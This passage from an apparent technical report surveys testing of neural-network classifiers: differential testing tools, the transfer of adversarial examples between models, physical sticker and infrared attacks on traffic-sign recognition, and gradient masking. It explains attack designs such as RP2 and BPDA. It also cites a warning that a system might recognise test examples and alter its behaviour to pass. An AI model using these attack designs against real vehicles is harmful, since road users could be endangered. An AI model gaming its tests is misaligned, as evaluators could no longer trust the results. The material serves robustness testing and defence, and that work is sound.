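Under the brightness constraint, each step can only make the whole picture brighter or darker, so a tester could produce much the same pictures without the gradient by trying one brightness level after another. Pei and colleagues used only this constraint for their image experiments, apart from a set of illustrations, so their counts for images are weak evidence of how much the gradients helped.

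### What it found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three for each of five data sets: handwritten digits, general photographs, frames from driving videos, PDF files and Android apps. The PDF and Android models had to recognise malicious software. Starting from 2,000 seeds per model, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the model disagreed with the other two for its data set. It found at least 1,969 for each photograph model. One driving model correctly steered left on the original frame but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

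The searches ran on a laptop. With the best step size for each data set, finding the first disagreement took 0.19 seconds for digits, 1.06 for photographs and 7.65 for Android apps. A step size that was too small raised the time for photographs to 9.3 seconds.

With the neuron term, the search found fewer but more varied disagreements. In one run on pictures of digits, the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776, while the average total change to a picture rose from 238 to 283. Pei and colleagues consider the number of disagreements a poor measure of test quality for images, because tiny changes to a picture on which the models disagree can produce many more disagreements with the same cause.

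They also retrained three digit networks after adding 100 of the generated pictures, labelled by majority vote, to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial pictures. The networks started at 98.3% to 99.0% accuracy, so a 3-point improvement can hardly be a plain gain on the usual test set. In another experiment, they compared a network trained on clean data with one whose training data had 30% of the nines mislabelled as ones. They used the disagreements to find 95.6% of the mislabelled pictures.

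### Models that are too similar

To learn when the search fails, Pei and colleagues made variants of a small digit network and counted the steps needed to separate each variant from the original:

| Difference from the original network | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 40 training epochs | 210 |
| 5 training epochs | 454 |
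| 10,000 training pictures | 257 |
| 100 training pictures | 616 |
| 1 training picture | None found in 1,000 steps |

The lower half of this table applies to a developer who compares a retrained or compressed model with its predecessor. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies an even closer pair, one language model run at two numerical precisions. Its tool, PrecisionDiff, adds a short piece of text to a user's request and combines the gradients of both versions to choose which parts of that text to change. After each change, it checks whether the two versions behave differently.

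DeepXplore also cannot find a mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but think it rarely matters, because developers build and train most networks independently. That is hard to accept given the measurements of correlated errors described earlier.

### Testing one model against its own earlier answer

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) dropped the second model in *DLFuzz*. Their tool also follows gradients, but its oracle is the model's label for the unchanged picture. It raises the scores of the next most likely labels and lowers the score of the original one, while activating selected neurons. They call this differential testing, but it is closer to an untargeted attack.

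This oracle works only if the changes stay small. On one network trained on photographs, DLFuzz changed the pictures by an average of 0.017 on the scale Guo and colleagues used, compared with 0.082 for DeepXplore. They looked at all 366 pictures DLFuzz generated and found none whose content had changed. DLFuzz was usually faster than DeepXplore, but on the largest network, with about 94,000 neurons, it took 16.7 seconds per picture to DeepXplore's 10.5 because choosing the neurons took so long.

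### Searching among realistic pictures

DiffGAN, a tool by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, needs neither gradients nor seeds. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell these pictures from real ones. The researchers trained the GAN on the models' test pictures and on rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, and brighter or darker copies of them. DiffGAN then searches over the 100 numbers instead of the pixels, so most of its results look like real pictures.

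The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random lists, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that score well on two measures. The first is the distance between the two models' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ:

D = ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ + 1 if the labels differ, and D = ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ otherwise

The added 1 matters near a decision boundary. Suppose that for one picture, the first model gives "50" and "60" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is 0.42, but both models output "50". For another picture, the first model gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the second gives 0.49 and 0.51. The distance is only 0.03, but the labels differ. Without the added 1, the search would rank the first picture higher.

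The second measure is how much a picture differs from those on which the search has already found a disagreement. On one pair of colour-picture models, a search guided only by the first measure found 109,146 disagreements, many of them near-duplicates. A search guided only by the second found 14,538, and one guided by both found 80,700, with nearly as much variety as the second search.

Finally, DiffGAN discards pictures that the discriminator rejects or that don't resemble any real picture closely enough. Across eight pairs of models, it found about four times as many disagreements in the same time as DRFuzz, which alters existing pictures. Three people judged samples from six of the pairs. They accepted 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's digits as valid, compared with 75% to 82% of DRFuzz's. For small colour photographs, they accepted 71% to 78% of DiffGAN's and 58% to 67% of DRFuzz's. More than a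 fifth of DiffGAN's colour pictures were therefore not usable tests.

For one pair of colour-picture models, the researchers estimate that two hours of searching produced about 113,000 valid disagreements. Nobody can review that many, so the variety of the pictures matters more than their number.

They also had people label 1,000 valid digit pictures for each of four pairs of models, to see which model was right. The more accurate model alone was right in 59% to 74% of cases, the less accurate one alone in 12% to 30%, and neither in 10% to 14%. These figures conflict with ETSI's description of the pseudo-oracle, which assumes that the system under test is misbehaving whenever the outputs differ. If the system were the more accurate model of the pair, that assumption would be wrong most of the time. ETSI does note that errors in the reference can cause false verdicts.

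*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) starts from seeds again but still searches in a compressed space. Its tool, LATTE, encodes a seed and an image from another class, moves the seed's encoding up to halfway towards the other, and decodes the result. The oracle can be either a second model or the tested model's output on the seed.

On house numbers from street photographs, two networks with about 96% accuracy disagreed on 4,991 of LATTE's 10,000 pictures. This high share calls for caution, because an 8 that has been changed halfway into a 3 may no longer be clearly an 8. Duan and colleagues measured how much the pictures differed from their seeds, but only in the single-model tests. They also say that a changed prediction does not prove an error.

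### Comparing techniques on the same models

Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) describe *Testing Deep Learning Models* as a first comparative study of several testing techniques, but they ran only metamorphic and mutation tests, both on handwritten digits. They judged differential testing and adversarial attacks from the literature and gave no running times.

Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, in line with a known rule. The digit network had 99.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell to 96.2% with rotation set to 30 degrees and to 75.0% at 60 degrees. Shifting the digits by up to a fifth of the picture's size reduced it to 56.1%. Training on pictures altered in the same ways raised accuracy to 98.8% for the 60-degree rotation and 98.6% for the shifts.

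Mutation testing deliberately damages a model to see whether the test pictures reveal the damage. Inverting neurons' outputs at a rate of 10% cut accuracy to 32.0%, a drop any tester would notice. Switching neurons at the same rate left accuracy at 94.6%, about two points lower than at a rate of 1%, so the test set detected that fault poorly.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the techniques complement each other, and they recommend combining adversarial attacks with either metamorphic tests or both differential and mutation tests. Only differential and metamorphic testing address the oracle problem, while attacks examine the model and its training data but need an outside oracle.

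The best available figures on the resources these searches need come from researchers who compared their own tool with older ones. SINVAD, Mimicry and CIT4DNN, listed in the table, also search compressed spaces.

| Models and source | Tool | Oracle | Failures found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph network, 20 seeds (Guo and colleagues) | DeepXplore | Other models | 13 | 10.5 s each |
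| | DLFuzz | Unchanged picture | 89 | 3.5 s each |
| Two digit networks (Aghababaeyan and colleagues) | DRFuzz | Other model | About 1,230 | 1 hour |
| | DiffGAN | Other model | About 5,030 | 1 hour |
| Two house-number networks (Duan and colleagues) | SINVAD | Other model | 738 | 14.3 s |
| | CIT4DNN | Other model | 2,463 | 11.2 s |
| | LATTE | Other model | 4,991 | 9.8 s |
| One colour-picture network (Duan and colleagues) | SINVAD | Unchanged picture | 684 | 13.5 s |
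| | Mimicry | Unchanged picture | 4,287 | 41.8 s |
| | LATTE | Unchanged picture | 5,513 | 9.6 s |

The rows are comparable only within each group, because the computers and pictures differed between groups. Duan and colleagues' times also exclude training the picture generators. The researchers' own tool performed best in every group.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) shows that such a ranking of tools may be of little use on other data. One tool, DeepFault, fooled the model with 1.0% of its pictures on a data set of simple images and with 90.0% on one of small colour photographs. Another, SINVAD, once reached 100%, but some of its pictures were plain black.

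### Adversarial examples that fool both models

DeepXplore's objective steers the search away from pictures that mislead every model, but an attacker has no reason to avoid them. If an adversarial example leads the system under test and the reference to the same wrong label, comparing their outputs does not reveal the error, so the reference fails as an oracle for that input.

This problem is common because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested models for medical images and found that adversarial examples made on one vision transformer fooled other transformers in 91.1% to 93.4% of cases. The rate between convolutional networks was 72% to 82.4%.

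A reference model with a different architecture is of limited help, because many adversarial examples fool both architectures. Adversarial examples that *TESSER* (2025) made on transformers fooled other transformers in 86.9% of cases and convolutional networks in 74.4%. With a different method, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reached nearly equal rates of 84.7% and 83.8%, respectively. The same method also fooled two commercial recognition services, one on 86% of 50 pictures and the other on 80%.

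Training the reference differently looks more promising. TESSER's rate fell to 53.6% against convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. These results all come from attacks designed to transfer. Ordinary attacks usually transfer less well, as Mądry and colleagues' experiments showed, so a tester who runs only those may overestimate how well the reference resists transferred attacks.

The transfer rates also overstate the problem in one respect. They count any wrong label, including cases where the two models give different wrong labels, which a comparison would still catch. Attackers who want a particular wrong label succeed much less often. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports average success rates of 1.0% to 7.7% against transformers for randomly chosen target labels, compared with 0.6% to 2.8% for an older method.

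The share of attacks that a comparison misses probably lies between the targeted and untargeted transfer rates, since two models can give the same wrong label even when the attacker didn't choose it. Suppose 100 adversarial pictures fool the sign classifier and 85 of them also fool the reference model. If the two models give the same wrong label for 40% of those 85, the comparison misses 34 attacks and flags 66. Both models are wrong in 51 of the flagged cases. If there were only two possible labels, the comparison would miss all 85.

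ETSI lists several explanations for transferability besides the non-robust features described earlier. Two models may have overlapping regions of wrong answers, which researchers call common adversarial subspaces. Transferability also depends on the size of the models' gradients and how closely they align. In the three-input example, the cosine of the angle between the gradients (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 2) is 0.98, where 1 would mean the same direction, so a change that lowers one score almost always lowers the other.

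If shared features in the data are the main cause, a reference model trained on other pictures should help more than one with a different architecture. But an accurate reference has to learn much of what the system under test learned, and it may pick up the same weaknesses.

ETSI considers transferability a good reason to build a database of adversarial examples, since examples made for one model can test many others. It also warns testers to make sure that a system doesn't recognise the test examples and change its behaviour to pass.

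### Oracles that do not need a second model

Comparing a model's answer with the label of the unchanged picture avoids the problem of transferability, because it doesn't matter how many other models the attack would fool. As in any attack, the label must be checked and the change must be too small to alter the right answer. DLFuzz meets only the second condition, since it uses the model's answer for the unchanged picture in place of a checked label. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. But if the model misreads a sign the same way before and after the change, the test passes.

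Larger changes need a metamorphic rule. ETSI gives the example sin x = sin(x + 2π). A tester can check a program against this rule without knowing the correct sine of any number. For a sign classifier, the rule could be that moderately darkening a picture must not change its label.

A rule holds only for certain inputs and a certain range of changes. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a publicly available network labels a photograph of a white shark "washbasin" after the photograph is flipped horizontally. A flipped shark is still a shark, so the network has failed. A flipped "turn left" sign becomes a "turn right" sign, so the rule has to require the new label. A flipped speed limit sign doesn't match any real sign, so no rule is valid for that change.

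Testers also need to choose the amount of change carefully. In Ahuja and colleagues' shift tests, accuracy dropped to 17% when digits could move by up to half the picture's size. Shifts that large may push part of a digit outside the picture, so some of these errors may not reflect a defect in the network.

Metamorphic rules suit detectors well. If a tester flips a street scene, the bounding boxes should move to mirrored positions, and if the tester adds an object without covering any others, the number of detections should rise. Ahuja and colleagues cite a study in which such rules exposed 71% of the bugs in image-classification software on average. Like a disagreement between two models, a broken rule shows that something is wrong but not which output is correct. Satisfying a rule doesn't show that the outputs are correct either, since a classifier that labels every picture "stop" would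 satisfy the darkening rule.

A tester can't use either oracle to judge a single new picture from the road. That requires a reference, preferably one that doesn't use pixels. A map of stop sign locations is unaffected by changes to the picture, but it will disagree with a correct classifier at every temporary sign it omits.

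## Physical attacks and natural disturbances on traffic-sign recognition

The searches described so far change the pixel values of a stored image. An attacker who wants to fool a passing car has to change something in the street, usually the sign, which the car's camera then photographs repeatedly. Rain, dirt and low sun also change the camera's images.

### Why a change to stored pixels can fail on the road

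A digital attack fits its change to one picture from one viewpoint. As a car drives towards a sign, the sign's width in the picture grows:

s = f · L / D

Here s is the sign's width in pixels, L is its real width, D is its distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose an attacker computes a fine pattern for a sign that is 416 pixels wide in the image. From 13 times as far away, the sign is 32 pixels wide, so each pixel averages about 169 pixels of the pattern. If the pattern alternates between slightly too light and slightly too dark, the average is close to the sign's normal colour and little of the attack remains.

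*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes further obstacles to physical attacks. A camera sensor may not register very small changes, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. Digital attacks often alter the background as well as the sign, but a physical attacker controls only the sign, and the background shifts as the car moves. For such reasons, physical attacks often need larger changes than digital ones (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025).

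The camera's software also adjusts exposure and colour before the classifier gets the picture. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify some of the frames in a video and take a majority vote, so an attack that works in one frame out of ten would not change the result.

### Designing one sticker for many viewpoints

Attackers deal with this by optimising a single change over many randomly chosen conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation. The version by Eykholt and colleagues, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, minimises this sum:

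λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), t)

As before, δ is the change and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. J is the loss for that label, and λ sets how strongly the attack penalises large changes. The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and copies with random crops and brightness changes. Tᵢ moves the sticker with the sign, so if the sign is rotated in a picture, the sticker rotates too.

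Averaging the loss over viewing angles changes which sticker design is selected. Suppose one sticker makes the classifier assign the target label a probability of 99% from straight ahead but 5% from the side, while another produces 60% from both. The average cross-entropy loss is about 1.5 for the first sticker and 0.5 for the second, so minimizing the average loss selects the second, although it is much less effective from straight ahead.

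M is a mask that confines the change to part of the sign. To place it, Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack change any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few places. They then put the stickers where the changes were concentrated and ran the attack again. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. A printable colour adds nothing to the score because one of its distances is zero.

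A patch or sticker visibly changes a limited area by as much as the attacker likes, whereas small pixel noise changes the whole picture by amounts that people hardly notice. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to look like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. An L∞ budget is useless for testing such attacks because a black sticker on a white letter changes pixels by the full range of values. The tester has to limit the sticker's area, position and colours instead.

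### The stop-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers and had full knowledge of both. LISA-CNN recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN used the German collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. For the laboratory test, they photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the field test, they drove towards each sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a smartphone and classified every tenth frame.

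| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Success in the laboratory | Success while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

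An attack counted as a success only if the classifier had labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. Otherwise, an error on a sign that was too far away to read would have counted as a successful attack.

Some of these attacks only narrowly succeeded. From 5 feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stickered sign a 39% probability of being "speed limit 45" and a 30% probability of being "stop", so a car that ignores uncertain labels would have ignored that one. The researchers also cropped each picture by hand to match the pictures they had used in the attack. With roughly random crops, the stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

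A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it, and critics objected that physical attacks did not fool detectors, as in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the exchange. Sceptics first doubted that any attack would survive realistic changes of viewpoint. After two groups produced attacks that did, the sceptics replied that detectors still withstood the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had attacked only classifiers, and that an improved version of RP2 now fooled the YOLO detector. The critics had a fair point about the original stickers, but it did not extend to the improved attack.

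In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found that later research had mostly reused the same two classifiers and the same black and white patches, so they tested attacks on more general networks.

The choice of network and training made a large difference in a small physical test reported in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Two printed RP2 bars covered about 19% of a real "speed limit 35" sign. Four ordinary networks, each given pictures from four distances, named the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The same four network designs named it correctly in 12 cases after training with a method meant to make them more robust. The longest distance was only 4.6 metres. The researchers had also computed the bars on other models, so an attacker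 with access to the tested networks might do better.

Attackers also don't have to touch the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) places a 30-centimetre display with rotating infrared lights in front of real signs. Drivers might not notice the lights because people cannot see infrared. At distances of 5 to 20 metres, the two models' labels for a "speed limit 30" sign included "speed limit 70" and "no vehicles". With the lights off, both models classified that sign correctly at every distance, so the light caused the errors, not the display blocking the view. A tester who searches only for stickers would miss this weakness.

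### What ordinary disturbances do

Natural disturbances are far more common than any of these devices. In its discussion of safety, ETSI TR 104 066 cites the study by Berghoff and colleagues, which involved researchers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

The robustness score that Berghoff and colleagues used is the share of correctly labelled pictures that withstood every change tried. The two German-sign classifiers scored as follows:

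| Disturbance | Smaller model (97.4% accuracy) | Larger model (99.0% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, same change everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| A limited number of pixels, any change (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Every pixel, small change (L∞) | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, different changes in different parts | 37.4% | 56.1% |
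| One sticker of varying position, size and angle | 33.8% | 27.2% |

A uniform change in brightness is the easiest lighting test to write, and both models did well on it. But a tree's shadow darkens only part of a sign, and the scores fell by 40 points or more when the test changed parts of the picture separately. A developer who had run only the uniform test would have concluded that the models handled lighting changes well.

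Berghoff and colleagues report that robustness depends at least partly on what the training pictures contain. Both models had trained on pictures with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in brightness and hue, and they did well on those changes. In the failures for the "priority road" sign, the team found direct sunlight, very low brightness, objects in front of the sign and backgrounds that resembled it. Developers can use these findings to decide what pictures to collect next.

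A sticker score of 27.2% means that for nearly three quarters of the pictures, at least one tested sticker placement fooled the larger model. A picture counts as a failure even if 99 out of 100 placements on it are harmless, so the score does not measure how often a random sticker would fool the model.

On a real road several disturbances nearly always occur together, so scores for single disturbances are likely to be too favourable. In one example, 94.7% of the pictures passed the test for shifting, 93.0% the test for scaling and 85.5% the test for both together. At most 12.3% (5.3% + 7.0%) can have failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined one. If the limits on shifting and scaling were the same in all three tests, at least 2.2% of the pictures withstood each change alone but failed when both were applied.

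Some of the same researchers later tried out a formal audit with the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues trained another classifier on the German signs, this time without altered training pictures, and required more than 90% accuracy in the worst case. The classifier failed on 2,580 pictures with simulated heavy rain, where its accuracy was about 79%, and under PGD with a budget of 0.3 its accuracy was about 21%.

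Both results are demonstrations. The pass mark was an example, and the researchers write that experts would have to judge whether the simulated rain is realistic. They also give the PGD budget without a norm or scale. The rain figure is an average over rainy pictures, so it cannot be compared with the worst-case scores in the table, even though both are percentages of German traffic signs. The researchers consider physical attacks a larger threat than digital ones like PGD, and more important to test.

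### Tests on cars that people can buy

Commercial sign classifiers are harder to attack than research classifiers because their makers publish neither the weights nor the training data. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers designed their changes to speed limit signs to be less noticeable to people, and they consistently fooled the system in real driving without access to its internals.

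*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tests commercial systems against published attacks. The attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than expected.

One likely reason is that commercial systems can remember a sign once they have detected it. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of frames and the camera takes 30 frames on the approach. If the frames are independent, the chance that the car misses the sign in all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The same memory helps an attack that makes the car recognise a sign that isn't there. Even if that attack succeeds in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. Frames a fraction of a second apart are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but a per-frame success rate still overstates the effect of hiding a sign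 and understates the effect of faking one.

Later results fit this explanation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a text-to-image model to design fake signs and tested them on cars from two leading brands. The researchers drove past each sign ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between runs. The car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of all runs.

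A high success rate with fake signs matters only if people don't mistake them for real signs, since anyone could put up a genuine 5 km/h sign and fool every car and driver on the street. The researchers also judged success by what the car displayed, so a car maker can't tell from their results whether the car would have braked.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how detection errors affect a simulated car's driving. They printed stop signs for five attacks, placed them at the roadside and filmed each one with a phone along the path of an approaching car, from 45 metres down to 4. They ran four detectors on the videos to measure detection rates in nine distance bands. The simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, while the simulator randomly dropped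 detections to match the measured rates. The car's software included an object tracker, a planner and the controls for braking and steering.

The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, but the car never crossed the stop line in any of the runs. The figures for one attack, RP2 on the YOLOv2 detector, help explain why:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected | Counted as attack success |
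|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0–0.1% | 99.9–100% |

The attack's success rate averages 71.2% over the nine bands, the highest of the five attacks. But beyond 20 metres the detector missed the unaltered sign too, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack reduced detection only within the last 10 metres. Counting only cases where the unaltered sign is recognised, as Eykholt and colleagues did, would have removed most of this success rate.

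Whether a difference at some distance matters depends on how far the car needs to stop. For a speed v and a deceleration a, the braking distance is:

d = v² / 2a

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. If the car has registered the sign before that point, a later miss does not help the attacker. An attack on YOLOv3 cut its detection rate to 38.2% between 20 and 25 metres, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was enough for a car at 30 mph to stop.

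The tracker registers an object after a few consecutive detections, typically three or four, and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. At 35 mph and 20 frames a second, a car covers 0.78 metres per frame. The detector must therefore miss an object for about 5 metres of travel before a tracker with a limit of 6 misses drops it, or about 31 metres if the limit is 40.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for this situation. They focused on distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector finds an unaltered sign, and chose sign sizes in proportion to how often a moving camera would record them. The rate of stop-line violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%, although the attack's overall success rate against the detector rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

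The original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. In simulations of a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial print, the published attack led to a collision in about 47% of runs and the redesigned one in about 82%.

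The simulator dropped each detection independently, which probably made the car look safer than it is. If each frame has a 60% chance of a miss, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Real misses tend to cluster, for example while the sign is in shadow, so the long runs of misses that make a tracker lose track of the sign are more likely than this calculation suggests.

To connect a wrong label with a wrong manoeuvre, a tester therefore needs the detection rate at each distance for both the altered and the unaltered sign, the tracker's rules, and the speed and braking the car will use. The tester also needs to know how the car uses the label and what other information it uses, such as a map. Alagarswamy and colleagues assign low safety relevance to a system that only shows signs to the driver. If the label also helps control the car's speed, they expect the system to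 fall under the lowest of ISO 26262's four safety levels.

### Are worst-case attacks worth testing?

Sceptics argue that attacks with a small pixel budget do not correspond to any hazard on the road. To add invisible noise to the pictures from a passing car's camera, they say, an attacker would have to break into the car, and could then do more serious harm. Rain and faded paint affect many signs every day. Berghoff and colleagues partly agree, writing that the effort an attack requires varies greatly, so not every attack is realistic for every use.

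Supporters of adversarial testing reply that random samples miss rare failures. If 1% of sticker positions fool a classifier on a given sign, a tester who tries 50 random positions has a 60% chance of finding none of them. Rare failures still matter because an attacker can search for one of these positions, and a single sticker there could mislead every passing car that runs the same model. The attacker doesn't need access to any of those cars. People already put stickers on signs for fun, so tampering is foreseeable.

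The sceptics are right that small pixel noise is a poor model of road hazards, though it remains an easy way to compare versions of a model. Their argument does not extend to worst-case search in general. Berghoff and colleagues applied the worst-case standard to uneven light and ordinary stickers, both of which occur on real roads, and found weaknesses that tests with uniform brightness had missed. A worst-case score does not measure frequency, so a tester who finds a bad combination of shadow and dirt still has to find out how often it occurs.

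*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines, for neural networks, the separate procedures used to analyse the risk of accidents and attacks in cars. The hazard analysis rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The threat analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. One example is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network report an empty road. The paper rates the impact of this attack as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high.

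Exposure is a useful measure for faded signs, because a road survey can count them. It works poorly for tampering, because an attacker who knows of a weakness can choose the junction where exploiting it does the most damage, and past counts of tampered signs would not predict that choice.

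## When a failed attack is evidence of robustness

If a sticker makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the model has a weakness, and anyone can confirm it by running the model again. A search that finds no such sticker is much less conclusive, because it may have missed one that works.

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 pictures of signs and allows any change within a fixed budget. One attack, then a stronger set of attacks, and finally a program that proves labels safe give these results:

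| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong label before any change | 100 |
| Broken by the first attack | 300 |
| Broken only by the stronger set | 80 |
| Neither broken nor proved safe | 110 |
| Proved safe for every change within the budget | 410 |

A tester who stopped after the first attack would report a robust accuracy of 60%. The stronger set of attacks lowers that to 52%, and the proofs give a lower bound of 41%, so the true figure for these pictures is between 41% and 52%. Better attacks can only narrow this range from above, and better proofs from below.

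How much the 110 undecided pictures matter depends on how good the attacks are. If the attacks find a harmful change in 95% of the pictures that have one, they missed about 20 pictures in addition to the 380 they broke. If they find one in only 80%, they missed about 95. Nobody knows this rate for a new model, and for some models it is close to zero.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common reason for a low attack success rate. Harmful inputs exist within the budget, but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them.

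In the earlier three-input example, the score was 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ and the input was (0.5, 0.4, −0.1). Suppose the developers add a step that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to any value now leaves the score at exactly 0.3, so the gradient is zero. PGD, started from the original input with a budget of 0.06, never moves and so fails. Yet the input (0.44, 0.46, −0.16) is within that budget and rounds to (0.4, 0.5, −0.2), which lowers the score to −0.3. The model would also have misclassified this input without the rounding, so the new step hid the weakness from PGD without removing it.

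A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence. Here the tester can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient and restore it when checking the label. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), finds the harmful input in one step. Extreme scores can also mask gradients, as the Carlini-Wagner attack showed with defensive distillation, and so can random choices inside the model.

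As Talluri recounts, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, by working around masked gradients. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, although the developers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks. That year Croce and Hein also re-tested 49 published models with one fixed set of attacks. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

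Talluri describes two cases from 2025 that show the problem persists. TRADES, a well-established training method, turned out to mask gradients with certain settings. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before classification, failed as a defense once researchers calculated its gradients correctly.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of attacks, consists of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with a targeted version of their DLR loss, a targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), and Square. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

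The user has nothing to tune, because Auto-PGD sets its own step size, and FAB and Square have few settings, for which the same values worked across models and data sets. A developer therefore cannot weaken the test, by accident or on purpose, by choosing a bad step size. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, and the two targeted attacks try nine wrong labels each, for a total of up to 1,900 gradient-based steps per picture.

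The table shows why one attack would not do. It gives the accuracy that remained, in per cent, for four of the models for small colour photographs:

| Unaltered pictures | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
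| 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the first model the attacks roughly agree, as a tester would hope. On the second, a tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. On the last, FAB failed on every image, while Square, which uses no gradients, did better than all the gradient-based attacks. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a typical sign of gradient masking.

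The last model also shows that AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A later run of Square with 30 restarts reduced the model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimal test for new defences.

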